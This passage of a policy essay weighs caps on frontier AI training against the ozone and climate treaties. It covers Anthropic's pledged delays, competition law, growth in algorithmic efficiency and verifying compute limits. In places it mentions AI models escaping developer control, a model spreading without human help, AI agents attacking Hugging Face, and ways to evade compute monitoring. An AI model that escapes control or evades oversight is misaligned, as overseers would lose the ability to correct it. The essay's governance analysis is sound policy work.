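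Amodei made these announcements in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks for legislation instead. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally and when they release it. They would also have to admit independent evaluators. Authorities could block a model that posed unacceptable risks or lacked the safeguards its abilities required. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next generation, and regulators could extend the wait. These rules would turn much of the voluntary programme into something close to Alaga and Schuett's required pausing.

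### Promises that outsiders can check

| Promise | What had happened by early December 2026 | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will admit evaluators with employee-like access | Six METR researchers had started, with some information off limits | METR's published findings, apart from the removed passages |
| OpenAI will do the same | It had bargained with outside reviewers over publication | Only what those reviewers are free to publish |
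| Anthropic will delay its next model until at least January | The company says it moved the start from November | A share prospectus that mentions a delay; the dates are Anthropic's own |
| Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next | It had announced a trial | Very little, unless evaluators report on it |
| Six companies will set up internal controls and outside audits | Their leaders had signed the White House accord | Whatever each company's auditor publishes |

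Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* stresses that outsiders could see little of Anthropic's delay. They never saw the original November date and will not see training begin. The best evidence is the prospectus Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public, in which the company said it had postponed pre-training for more than a month. Because a false statement there could have legal consequences, the newsletter accepts that Anthropic moved something in its schedule.

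The 14-day rule is harder to check, because somebody has to decide whether an experiment is safety research or capability research. Anthropic now makes that decision itself. METR's researchers are well placed to notice if the company stretches the definition, but they would need permission to see how staff use the models and freedom to report what they saw.

### When a rival keeps going

According to the newsletter Tech Trenches, Anthropic offered in June to slow down only if every rival did too. The newsletter said Anthropic would never have to keep this promise, because at least one rival would never slow down. Anthropic's delay of its next model did not depend on rivals, but it was short, and Anthropic alone decides when it ends. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors.

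Developers could sign a contract that penalises any company that breaks the pause. But Alaga and Schuett point out that courts are often reluctant to force a company to keep such a promise, so it could pay the fine and carry on training. They suggest tying fines to revenue, or having cloud companies agree by contract to cut off computing power during a pause. Several leading developers own their data centres, so cutting off cloud computing would not stop all of them.

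Amodei answers that good practices spread through competition for staff. He says companies become more interested in a safety practice when recruits who turned them down say they chose Anthropic because of it. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators fits this account. But admitting evaluators is a far smaller sacrifice for a company than a year's delay, so the example doesn't show that rivals would copy a slowdown.

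Not every large company wants a joint slowdown. Alberto's list of supporters includes nobody from Meta or Nvidia, although some Meta employees signed the July letter. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, welcomed the White House accord because its controls and audits should give people more confidence in the technology. Nvidia sells the chips that developers train on, so it has a reason to prefer more training.

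Chinese developers are outside all of these arrangements. Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that American pauses would be too short for Chinese developers to catch up. If Scher and colleagues are right that the closest Chinese company is about six months behind, American companies could delay by six weeks and still be ahead, but the extra year or two that Amodei wants would be much riskier unless China slowed down too. He would keep restricting chip exports to protect the American lead.

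### Is 14 days enough?

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei wants to ease off the accelerator, while Häggström wants to stop the car.

Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of recursive self-improvement and a critical level of ability, which he considers optimistic. A 14-day wait after each generation would add 84 days. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add 360 to 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months, which is within the year or two that Amodei says would help. Both figures are upper limits because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait.

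Other critics doubt there is anything to slow down. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology accuses the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train". The case for concern became somewhat stronger in November, when METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That is still far from AI building its successors alone, which Amodei agrees it cannot yet do.

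### Competition law

An agreement among rivals to delay their products resembles a cartel. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements between companies that restrict competition, and Section 1 of the American Sherman Act forbids unreasonable restraints of trade. Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not competition lawyers, warn that American courts may not excuse such an agreement even if it serves the public. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging".

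Companies could reduce the legal risk by making their promises separately, without discussing them with one another. A mutual auditor could pass test results between rivals so that they don't have to talk directly. Alaga and Schuett also advise companies not to agree to any terms on prices or output that would bring them a profit, and not to retaliate against companies that stay out.

These precautions would make a slowdown weaker. Each separate promise binds only the company that makes it, and a ban on retaliation takes away the developers' best way to pressure a company that refuses to join. The Montreal Protocol's parties could refuse to trade CFCs with outsiders because they were governments, but AI companies that tried something similar might end up in court.

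Governments could solve the problem by granting an exemption, as they have in other industries on matters of public importance, or by ordering the slowdown themselves. Either option would lose some of the speed that made an agreement between companies attractive.

### Who gains from slowing down

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting Anthropic set the pace while it is ahead. A freeze would protect the leaders from everyone behind them. Alaga and Schuett warn that a leading developer could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold up its competitors. Under a system with several auditors, a company that had fallen behind might do the same to catch up. Alaga and Schuett recommend open testing methods and whistleblower protection, since faking a result would probably require several teams to cooperate.

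The objection applies more strongly to some limits than to others. A rule that nobody may train a model larger than today's largest would preserve the leaders' position. But Anthropic's 14-day wait restricts only a company whose model advances the frontier, which lets the others catch up. Amodei also agrees that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they follow the rules.

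A company can benefit from a limit and still be right to support it. DuPont backed international limits on CFCs that would also bind its competitors, and those limits created a market for the substitutes it could make. Anthropic has a similar interest in a law that would impose on its rivals the evaluators and delays it has already accepted. But governments made and enforced the rules DuPont supported, and DuPont could expect to sell substitutes once CFCs were gone. Frontier developers have no substitute product, and their investors expect them to keep building better models.

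## The case against a cap: why AI is said to differ from ozone and climate

The lack of a substitute is one of several reasons people give for doubting that the ozone and climate treaties are a useful guide to AI. Some of these sceptics want the United States to win the AI race, some would rather regulate how people use AI, and some think a delay would cause more deaths than it prevented. Others want a treaty but admit that the precedents don't fit well.

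### A technology with a thousand uses

Treaties on weapons usually work by counting them. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that a "count-and-cap" approach to AI is a category error. The same model can write a legal brief, draft a phishing email and help design a protein, and an inspector would see no difference between these uses. Their paper, which the National Institute for Public Policy published in July 2026, recommends that the United States instead deny China chips, chip-making tools and skilled staff, and develop AI as quickly as possible. According to a note at the end, Claude 4.7 largely wrote the part containing the category-error argument, and the ideas came from a conversation between the model and one of the authors.

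AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes a similar case. Nuclear technology supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and its most important use is in bombs, so governments could build a system around one danger. AI has uses in almost every industry, and the article favors governing it through bodies like the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for a widely used technology.

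But CFCs had many uses too. CNN Money (1988) reported that some 5,000 American industrial customers bought them for products from egg cartons to building insulation, and that hospitals sterilised equipment with them. The Montreal Protocol's parties could ignore nearly all of these uses because they counted what the factories made. A training cap would also apply before anyone uses the product, because it would limit the compute used to train a model, whether people later use that model to write briefs or phishing emails.

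*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that the most advanced AI chips are specialised, so monitoring them would hardly affect other computing. Dodge and Hochberg's policy also depends on officials knowing where the chips go. However, a blockade would still slow China down even if some chips got through. A treaty that only one side kept would leave that side worse off, and Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat.

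Because AI has so many uses, governments would give up more by limiting it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Chemical and biological weapons are often ineffective in battle, and nuclear weapons are valuable only to the military. AI could bring both military and economic advantages, so governments have two strong reasons to build it. CFCs were commercially useful but offered no comparable military advantage.

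### How much money is at stake

Aaron Scher, who helped write the MIRI draft treaty, says the AI industry is also much larger than the CFC industry was. His August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher 2025), put the CFC market at around $10 billion at the time of the Montreal Protocol, and the shares of the chip designer Nvidia at $4 trillion. The second figure is 400 times the first, but the two aren't directly comparable, because a market is a year's sales, while a company's share value reflects all the profits investors expect it to make in future. Scher's rough guess is that the AI industry is about thirty times larger, or one and a half orders of magnitude.

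The gap is smaller when sales are compared with sales. In March 1988, *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, in the Los Angeles Times, valued the CFC market at $2.7 billion a year, or about $7 billion in 2025 money. This is consistent with *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, in the same newspaper, which put DuPont's CFC sales at $600 million a year, about a quarter of world supply. Nvidia's sales in the year to January 2025 were about $130 billion, roughly eighteen times the inflation-adjusted CFC market, and they have grown since.

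The size of a market is a poor guide to the cost of restricting it, though. American companies spent $750 million a year on CFCs but used them to produce goods and services worth $27 billion, according to a trade group cited by CNN Money. If those companies had been unable to switch to substitutes, a ban would have cost them far more than the price of the chemicals. The Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* reported that an industry group expected the treaty to cost the United States at least $1 billion by the end of the century.

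A training cap would likewise not wipe out Nvidia's sales, because people would still need chips to run existing models. They would lose the value of the models that nobody trained. Nobody can measure that value, but Nvidia's share price includes investors' guess at it. The $4 trillion valuation is therefore some indication of how hard the industry would fight a cap, even though it should not be compared with a year's sales of CFCs.

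Scher answers that an uncontrollable superintelligence would destroy its builder too, a point also made in the MIRI draft. This argument persuades only people who already believe that losing control is likely.

### The missing substitute

In 1988 DuPont officials still thought substitutes for key uses of CFCs, mainly refrigeration, were at least five years away, the Los Angeles Times reported, although the usual account is that governments banned CFCs because chemists had something better. But the company could see a business in substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that international regulation offered DuPont and a few other producers newer, more lucrative markets. A Greenpeace paper, *Du Pont*, quotes the head of the company's CFC division, who saw "a tremendous market potential" if regulation eliminated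 70 per cent of a $3 billion market.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists identifiable alternatives, a clear scientific consensus and financial help for poorer countries among the conditions for the Montreal Protocol's success.

Supporters of a cap answer that existing AI can serve as the substitute. Scher and colleagues would keep current applications available, and the AI Futures Project suggests that governments could enforce a temporary pause by making companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Three Berkeley professors go further in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, published in October 2026. Under their "hardwired pause", factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. Some of these chips would have the model's weights built into the circuit.

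Such chips already exist, but buyers have little reason to invest in them while each model is soon out of date. A pause would remove that problem. DuPont's CFC substitutes also needed a legal limit to create a market. The comparison works better for chip makers than for AI developers, since chip makers would have a new product to sell.

For users, the reply is partly right. Someone who uses a chatbot to check contracts could keep doing so under a cap. But refrigerators with the new coolant kept food as cold as the old ones did, while today's models cannot do everything a stronger model might. Narrow systems like AlphaFold could provide some of the scientific benefits, but they would not replace a general system that can do almost any job, or give an army the advantage it hopes to get from one. Much of the investment in AI is a bet on capabilities that existing models lack.

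### When the first to cheat may win for good

A country that cheats on a climate agreement gains a little each year and still has to live with the changing climate. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that AI is different because a country that cheats might win permanently. AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

The essay begins with fishing. Every crew is tempted to take too much, but once the fish are gone there is nothing left to take, and everyone can see why. Crews also meet again next season and can punish those who cheated. Over time, then, cooperation becomes more attractive than cheating. The essay ranks the outcomes for each player from 1 to 4, with 4 the best:

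| | Both hold back | Cheating while the other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing or climate, short term | 3 | 4 |
| Fishing or climate, long term | 4 | 3 |
| AGI, short or long term | 3 | 4 |

AI does not run out when people use it, outsiders can hardly see a rival's lead or its safety failures, and the winner of a race to AGI may be able to prevent any further competition. With nuclear weapons, a country that has been attacked can still strike back, but a country that loses the race to a controllable superintelligence might have no way to respond.

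The essay also gives the best reply, which is that winning is worth something only if the winner can control what it has built, and racing makes that less likely. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* makes the related point that superintelligence would be autonomous, whereas people decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. An AI Frontiers article replies differently, arguing that AI is useful in proportion to how good it is. Even an old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, but a slightly weaker model is only slightly less useful, so coming second might be tolerable. The article accepts that superintelligence could change this.

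Neither reply removes the danger, because governments will race for a prize they believe in, whether or not it exists. According to the essay, evidence of powerful models escaping their developers' control might change governments' minds.

But its account of climate is too hopeful. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, even though warming has been visible for decades. Ozone is a better example of evidence changing people's minds. In February 1988 three American senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs, and in March its chairman refused, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. Three weeks later, after scientists had reported ozone losses of 1.7 to 3 per cent over the Northern Hemisphere, the company reversed its decision.

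If the essay is right, its argument is a stronger objection to modeling an AI agreement on climate treaties than to a cap itself. Governments can start with weak climate pledges and tighten them later because no single year decides the outcome. If one breach of an AI agreement could decide the outcome, a weak start would be reckless, and the parties would need strict limits and close monitoring from the beginning.

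### The lives a delay would cost

Most defenders of rapid AI development mention its benefits in general terms, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to calculate them in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and prefers that of a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in an operation but will die without one. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that people could control might cure most of what kills them.

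Bostrom's simplest model counts only people alive today and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years, because so few people die at that age. Let *x* be the chance that launching it kills everyone immediately. Launching now, compared with never launching at all, raises life expectancy if

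(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same sum would allow a risk of at most 33 per cent.

Few people would accept the first result as a guide to policy. The model treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to a plan that certainly kills 97 per cent of people and gives the rest 1,400 years each, because the average is the same. Almost nobody would agree to that plan. The model also ignores people not yet born. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* gives the usual reply that extinction would prevent all future generations from living, so even a small reduction in that risk matters more than delayed cures. The essay disputes whether this follows from utilitarianism, the view that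 we should maximise total welfare.

Bostrom's fuller model also allows for waiting while researchers make AI safer, and its results are more moderate. In this model, launching as soon as possible is usually best when the initial risk is low, and the best delay is typically under ten years when the risk is higher. If the risk is extremely high and safety research achieves almost nothing, it is best never to launch. The model's best delay is generally longer for people who care less about the distant future, unless they expect life after superintelligence to be much better than life now.

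This argument counts more against a halt of several decades, which MIRI is prepared for, than against a short one. But Bostrom would also time the delay differently. Under many of his assumptions, developers should move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. A cap imposed today would instead slow them before they reach AGI, and he warns that a badly designed pause could be worse than none.

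Most proposals for a cap include a plan for ending it, because a cap would give up some of AI's benefits. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed several arms control and environmental treaties, including the Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement, and found none with a clause stating what must be achieved before the whole treaty lapses. Governments would need such a clause for AI because people would want the benefits as soon as they could have them safely, whereas nobody wanted CFCs back once substitutes were available.

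A fixed end date for a pause would be easy to check, but developers could spend the pause preparing to race once it ended. Governments could instead let a council of experts decide when AI was safe enough, though they might not accept its judgement. Finke's compromise is to begin with a fixed period and immediately set up an organisation to work out the conditions for resuming development.

### Who would hold the power

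A cap on AI training would give a great deal of power to the body that enforces it and to any company whose rivals are forbidden to catch up. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University worry mainly about governments. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that controls on the spread of AI would have to keep getting stricter, because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium and rivals can match the best models within months. Governments might first restrict chips, then models that anyone can download, and finally the research people may publish. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could still make these controls ineffective.

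Their alternative is to make society more resilient to attacks. Software companies responded to computer worms by paying people to report weaknesses, testing programs automatically and issuing fixes more quickly, rather than by restricting access to the internet. Governments could similarly help hospitals and power grids find weaknesses in their systems, and could screen orders for synthetic DNA. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, also favours controlling dangerous uses. It reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend its most capable models, but that rival systems could already reproduce the weakness that prompted the order.

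That episode shows why restricting one company may achieve little, which is the reason supporters give for a joint limit. Kapoor and Narayanan are writing about people who misuse AI. Better defences would help against those people with or without a cap, but would protect less well against a superintelligence that could find ways around them.

Kapoor and Narayanan's strongest warning is that emergency powers tend to bypass normal democratic scrutiny. A treaty does not have to bypass it. The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously in March 1988, after public debate. The MIRI draft is more open to the objection, because a two-member council could change the limits for everyone else and officials could forbid research.

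Companies might also gain power from a cap. The Berkeley professors concede that developers of approved models could become "privileged monopolists" unless governments regulated them. American officials had a similar worry after the ozone treaty. The Los Angeles Times article *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty* reported the Environmental Protection Agency's calculation that cuts in CFC production would raise prices and could bring producers $7.2 billion in extra profits. The agency proposed fees to recover the money. Governments could do the same with AI if they planned for it in advance.

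Leaving AI development uncapped would not spread power evenly either. Simon Chesterman, a professor of law, argues in Just Security that power is already moving from states to companies. Universities released most machine learning models in 2014, but by 2022 all but three of the dozens of significant models came from companies. In 2021 the US government set aside $1.5 billion for academic AI research outside defence, about as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone.

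Chesterman worries that the companies best placed to restrain AI don't much want to, and that the countries most in favour of restraint have little influence. Governments fear that strict rules will drive research abroad, and international organisations rarely give companies a formal role. He doesn't conclude that limits are pointless, and in 2021 he proposed an international AI agency.

His argument makes AI look very different from nuclear weapons, which governments own. It separates AI less clearly from CFCs, because private companies made those too and the parties regulated them through national law. The difference is that governments now depend on AI companies for much of what they know about the technology they would regulate.

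### How much agreement there was on ozone

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) contrasts the lack of international agreement about AI's risks with the united response to the bombing of Hiroshima. Chesterman makes the same comparison and adds that AI has produced no evidence of its destructive power as visceral as that bombing. He wrote before AI agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, but nobody was hurt in that attack.

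AI researchers disagree about how superhuman AI would turn out. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023, and 68 per cent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Yet between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median estimate on one such question was 5 per cent. The survey predates today's models, so opinion may have shifted, but the answers varied too widely to be called a consensus.

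However, governments acted on ozone before the scientific consensus was complete. According to NJIT's chronology, the Antarctic expedition that identified chlorine chemicals as the main cause of the ozone loss ended in October 1987, a month after governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, and scientists found losses over the Northern Hemisphere the following March.

People who say that a cap on AI must wait for scientific agreement like that on ozone are therefore asking for more agreement than the negotiators had in 1987. But those negotiators agreed to a smaller restriction than supporters of an AI cap want. They chose to halve the use of one family of chemicals over a decade, and further measurements could soon show whether they were right. No instrument can measure how close the world is to an uncontrollable AI, and better tests of existing models might leave researchers as divided as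 before.

### Objections to a comparison and objections to a limit

| Objection | Comparison it weakens | Does it count against limits in general? |
|---|---|---|
| AI has too many uses to count | Weapons treaties | No, since a limit on training does not depend on the use |
| Far more money is at stake | Ozone | Only by making every limit harder to agree |
| AI has no full substitute | Ozone | Yes, and more so the longer the limit lasts |
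| The first to cheat may win for good | Climate | It counts against weak limits more than strict ones |
| Delay costs lives and growth | Ozone | Yes, in proportion to the delay |
| A limit concentrates power | Ozone, to a lesser degree | Yes, though its design matters and so does the power companies already have |
| Experts disagree about the danger | Nuclear weapons, and ozone after 1988 | Yes, for a government that thinks the danger is small |

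An objection to one comparison can leave the case for a limit intact. If AI is unlike a missile, governments can drop the missile treaties as a model and still cap training. The losses in lives, growth and political power are harder to dismiss, because they don't depend on a comparison with the Montreal Protocol or any other treaty. They increase with the length of the limit, from very small under Anthropic's 14-day wait to large under a ban lasting decades.

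How much it is acceptable to give up depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much a delay would reduce the risk. Two governments could agree on every row of the table and still reach opposite decisions if one put the chance of losing control of AI at 1 in 10 and the other put it at 1 in 10,000.

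## Whether computing power can be counted and capped like a chemical

A tonne of a given CFC always destroys about the same amount of ozone, so the Montreal Protocol's parties could protect the ozone layer by limiting the tonnes produced. A compute cap depends on a similar link between the number of calculations in a training run and the danger of the resulting model. Governments could probably count the calculations, but the link to danger is weaker than it is for CFCs because each year developers can train a more capable model with the same number of calculations.

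### A narrower supply chain than CFCs had

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters have agreed to control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. No CFC producer dominated its market the way TSMC dominates advanced processors, so the Montreal Protocol had to restrain several producers in several countries.

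A handful of suppliers also dominate the fast memory that AI chips need, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Barnett, who works at MIRI, thinks nobody is likely to find a simpler way of making the chips soon, because new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature.

There are also few large buyers. Belfield thought international rules could focus on the five to ten biggest companies, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Very large projects would be hard to hide. Belfield projected that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which might be possible by 2030, would need 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

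But the strictest proposals would ban runs far smaller than these. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 H100 chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which MIRI's ban begins, in about twelve days. The chips would cost roughly $31 million at 2025 prices. The size of frontier data centres helps governments enforce a cap near the frontier, but it helps much less with a cap a hundred times lower.

Chips also last for years, whereas a factory that uses a CFC has to keep buying more. A limit on chip production would therefore slow the growth of the world's computing power without reducing it, and a developer with few chips could run them for longer.

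### How a fixed cap loosens

Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly, and they have been improving for years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.

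Suppose governments cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and algorithmic efficiency triples every year. After one year, a run at the cap achieves what would have taken 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. After three years, developers who obey the cap can achieve what would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 27 times the cap and more than the 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP used for GPT-4. To hold capability steady, governments would have had to cut the cap to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP by then.

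The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the pre-training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Newer estimates are mostly higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly developers learn to match existing abilities with less compute. It finds gains of 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025, depending on how the results are averaged. It forecasts a gain of about 20 times over the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is 10 times a year, with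 an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50, though he suggests that his guess might vary from day to day.

The choice of estimate makes an enormous difference after three years:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could then match, in FLOP at the start | Compared with GPT-4 | Cap needed to hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (low end of Ho's range) | 8 × 10²⁴ | about 0.4 times | 1.3 × 10²³ |
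| 3 times (the 2024 study, rounded) | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | about 1.3 times | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 10 times (Ho's best guess) | 10²⁷ | about 48 times | 10²¹ |
| 20 times (expected by MIRI's author) | 8 × 10²⁷ | about 380 times | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |

At Ho's rate, the cap would have to fall within three years to the amount of computing a single H100 could do in about twelve days.

The estimates vary so much because companies often keep their training compute secret, and models soon reach the top score on many tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a particularly misleading example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well, with around a fifth of the training compute. If that were a monthly trend, efficiency would rise 244-million-fold in a year.

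The Montreal Protocol gives each CFC a fixed weight for the ozone it destroys, but a FLOP's weight would have to rise every year by an unknown amount. The Protocol's adjustment procedure would also be too slow, because a proposal takes at least a year to come into effect. If each FLOP achieved three times as much every year, a new cap would already be three times too loose when it took effect.

The same problem affects the size at which governments must monitor chip clusters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold would have to shrink by a factor of three each year. Their limit of 16 H100s would fall below a single chip within three years. Hardware prices also fall by a factor of about 1.3 a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). After three years of both trends, about $8,000 would buy the training ability that cost $500,000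 at the start.

### Whether a cap would slow these gains

All these estimates come from a period when developers were using more compute every year. A cap would prevent that growth, and some of the gains might stop.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed, to find the sources of gains in algorithmic efficiency. An earlier estimate put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000 times. At small scales, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100 times, even after including improvements they had not tested themselves.

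Most of the explained gain in training efficiency came from two changes that help large runs more than small ones. One was the Transformer, a 2017 network design that replaced the older LSTM. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The other was a better rule for deciding how much data to use with a model of a given size. As training runs grew, both changes saved more compute, which looked like a steady stream of new inventions. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the measured gains would have been much smaller without the growth in compute.

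If this is right, a cap would slow algorithmic progress just by stopping runs from growing, and the threefold figure may then be too high. But the largest run in these experiments used around 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of MIRI's limit, and Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate to larger runs.

There is also evidence that models improve without more compute. Ho compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model that used about the same amount of training compute. The later model does substantially better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies gains of 2 to 5 times a year. He thinks much of the progress comes from better training data, including data produced by larger models. Training on data from a larger model is called distillation. In an early example, a small model kept 97 per cent of a larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute.

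Most proposed caps would leave today's large models in use, so developers could keep distilling them into smaller ones. This would let small models catch up with today's frontier but not pass it. A cap might therefore slow progress at the frontier much more than it would slow the spread of existing abilities to people with little compute.

A cap could also make it harder to invent new methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, worked out how much compute researchers had used to develop 36 pre-training improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. But about half would have been possible even if no project could use more compute than it took to train GPT-2, roughly a five-hundredth of MIRI's limit. The Transformer's inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight chips.

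Barnett counted only published experiments, so he missed failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that a University of Chicago team reached the opposite conclusion, finding that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Research also requires more compute over time. If Barnett's trend continues, a typical improvement that needs training experiments would use 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, so a cap might slow research more than it would have in the past.

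Researchers could invent the Transformer with little compute, but it saved the most compute in large runs. Under a cap, researchers might keep inventing methods that nobody could use to full effect. A country that broke the agreement could then apply several years' worth of these methods at once. This is a better argument for MIRI's restrictions on research than the yearly efficiency figure alone.

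AI systems may also take over more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in training compute or human labour if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the figure for recent models is 9 per cent and rising. If it passed 15 per cent, freezing compute would no longer be enough to stop progress from speeding up.

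### Running models longer and training them in many places

A cap on training also leaves out the compute used to run a finished model. A developer who reached the training limit could still get better answers by using more compute to run the model. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while underlying computing capacity had grown only 2.6 times. The count of chips therefore understated the growth in what people could do with them.

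Unlike a ton of CFC, which can escape into the air only once, a trained model can be copied repeatedly. Barnett says a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can run on a few. Once a dangerous model existed, a cap on training would come too late, and governments would have to monitor much smaller groups of chips. Monitoring might still be manageable if the model became dangerous only after very long calculations, because those would need a large data centre that inspectors were already watching.

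Developers may also learn to spread one training run over many small sites, each below the size that governments monitor. This is difficult today because the chips must exchange a lot of data, but leading companies and smaller groups are publishing better methods. Governments could lower the permitted cluster size, cap the memory of unmonitored clusters, or ask internet providers to look for unusual traffic. Barnett admits that a skilled opponent might evade the traffic checks.

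### How governments could lose the option

Barnett's *The Closing Window* (August 2026) examines whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to later. It describes fifteen developments that would make this harder and assesses how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Area | What could go wrong | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Governments lose track of existing chips or new production, or somebody defeats the monitoring | Only with difficulty, though they could repair the monitoring |
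| Training limits | Algorithms improve, new methods appear, training spreads over many sites, or research restrictions fail | Almost impossible for better algorithms and new methods; difficult for the others |
| Dangerous models | A developer trains or releases one, or a model spreads without human help | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI, companies gain influence, states refuse inspections, nobody enforces the rules, or geopolitics changes | Yes in most cases, but difficult for social dependence and geopolitical change |

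The political obstacles that people usually cite against a treaty, such as a government's refusal to admit inspectors, are among the easier ones to reverse, because governments can change their minds. A government cannot make researchers forget an algorithm. It also could not prove to a rival that it had deleted a dangerous model, because developers make many copies during training and the largest open models, at about a terabyte, fit on a portable drive.

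Barnett also sees no reliable sign that would warn governments before they passed the point of no return. He recommends that they begin tracking chips, keep chip-making concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor how people use chips, and require companies to report their models' abilities. He also recommends that the United States and China start exchanging information. None of these steps would stop AI development, and he thinks they would cost relatively little now.

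Delaying limits on AI may remove the means of control as well as increase the danger. A delay in the ozone negotiations would have added chlorine to the atmosphere, but governments could still have closed the same factories ten years later.

Barnett's argument depends on the assumption that no existing model is catastrophically dangerous. His definition includes any model that could substantially help build a dangerous one. METR's finding that AI has nearly doubled the pace of improvement at Anthropic makes the assumption harder to defend. If the assumption is already false, a training cap alone would not be enough.

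### When to change the limit and when to lift it

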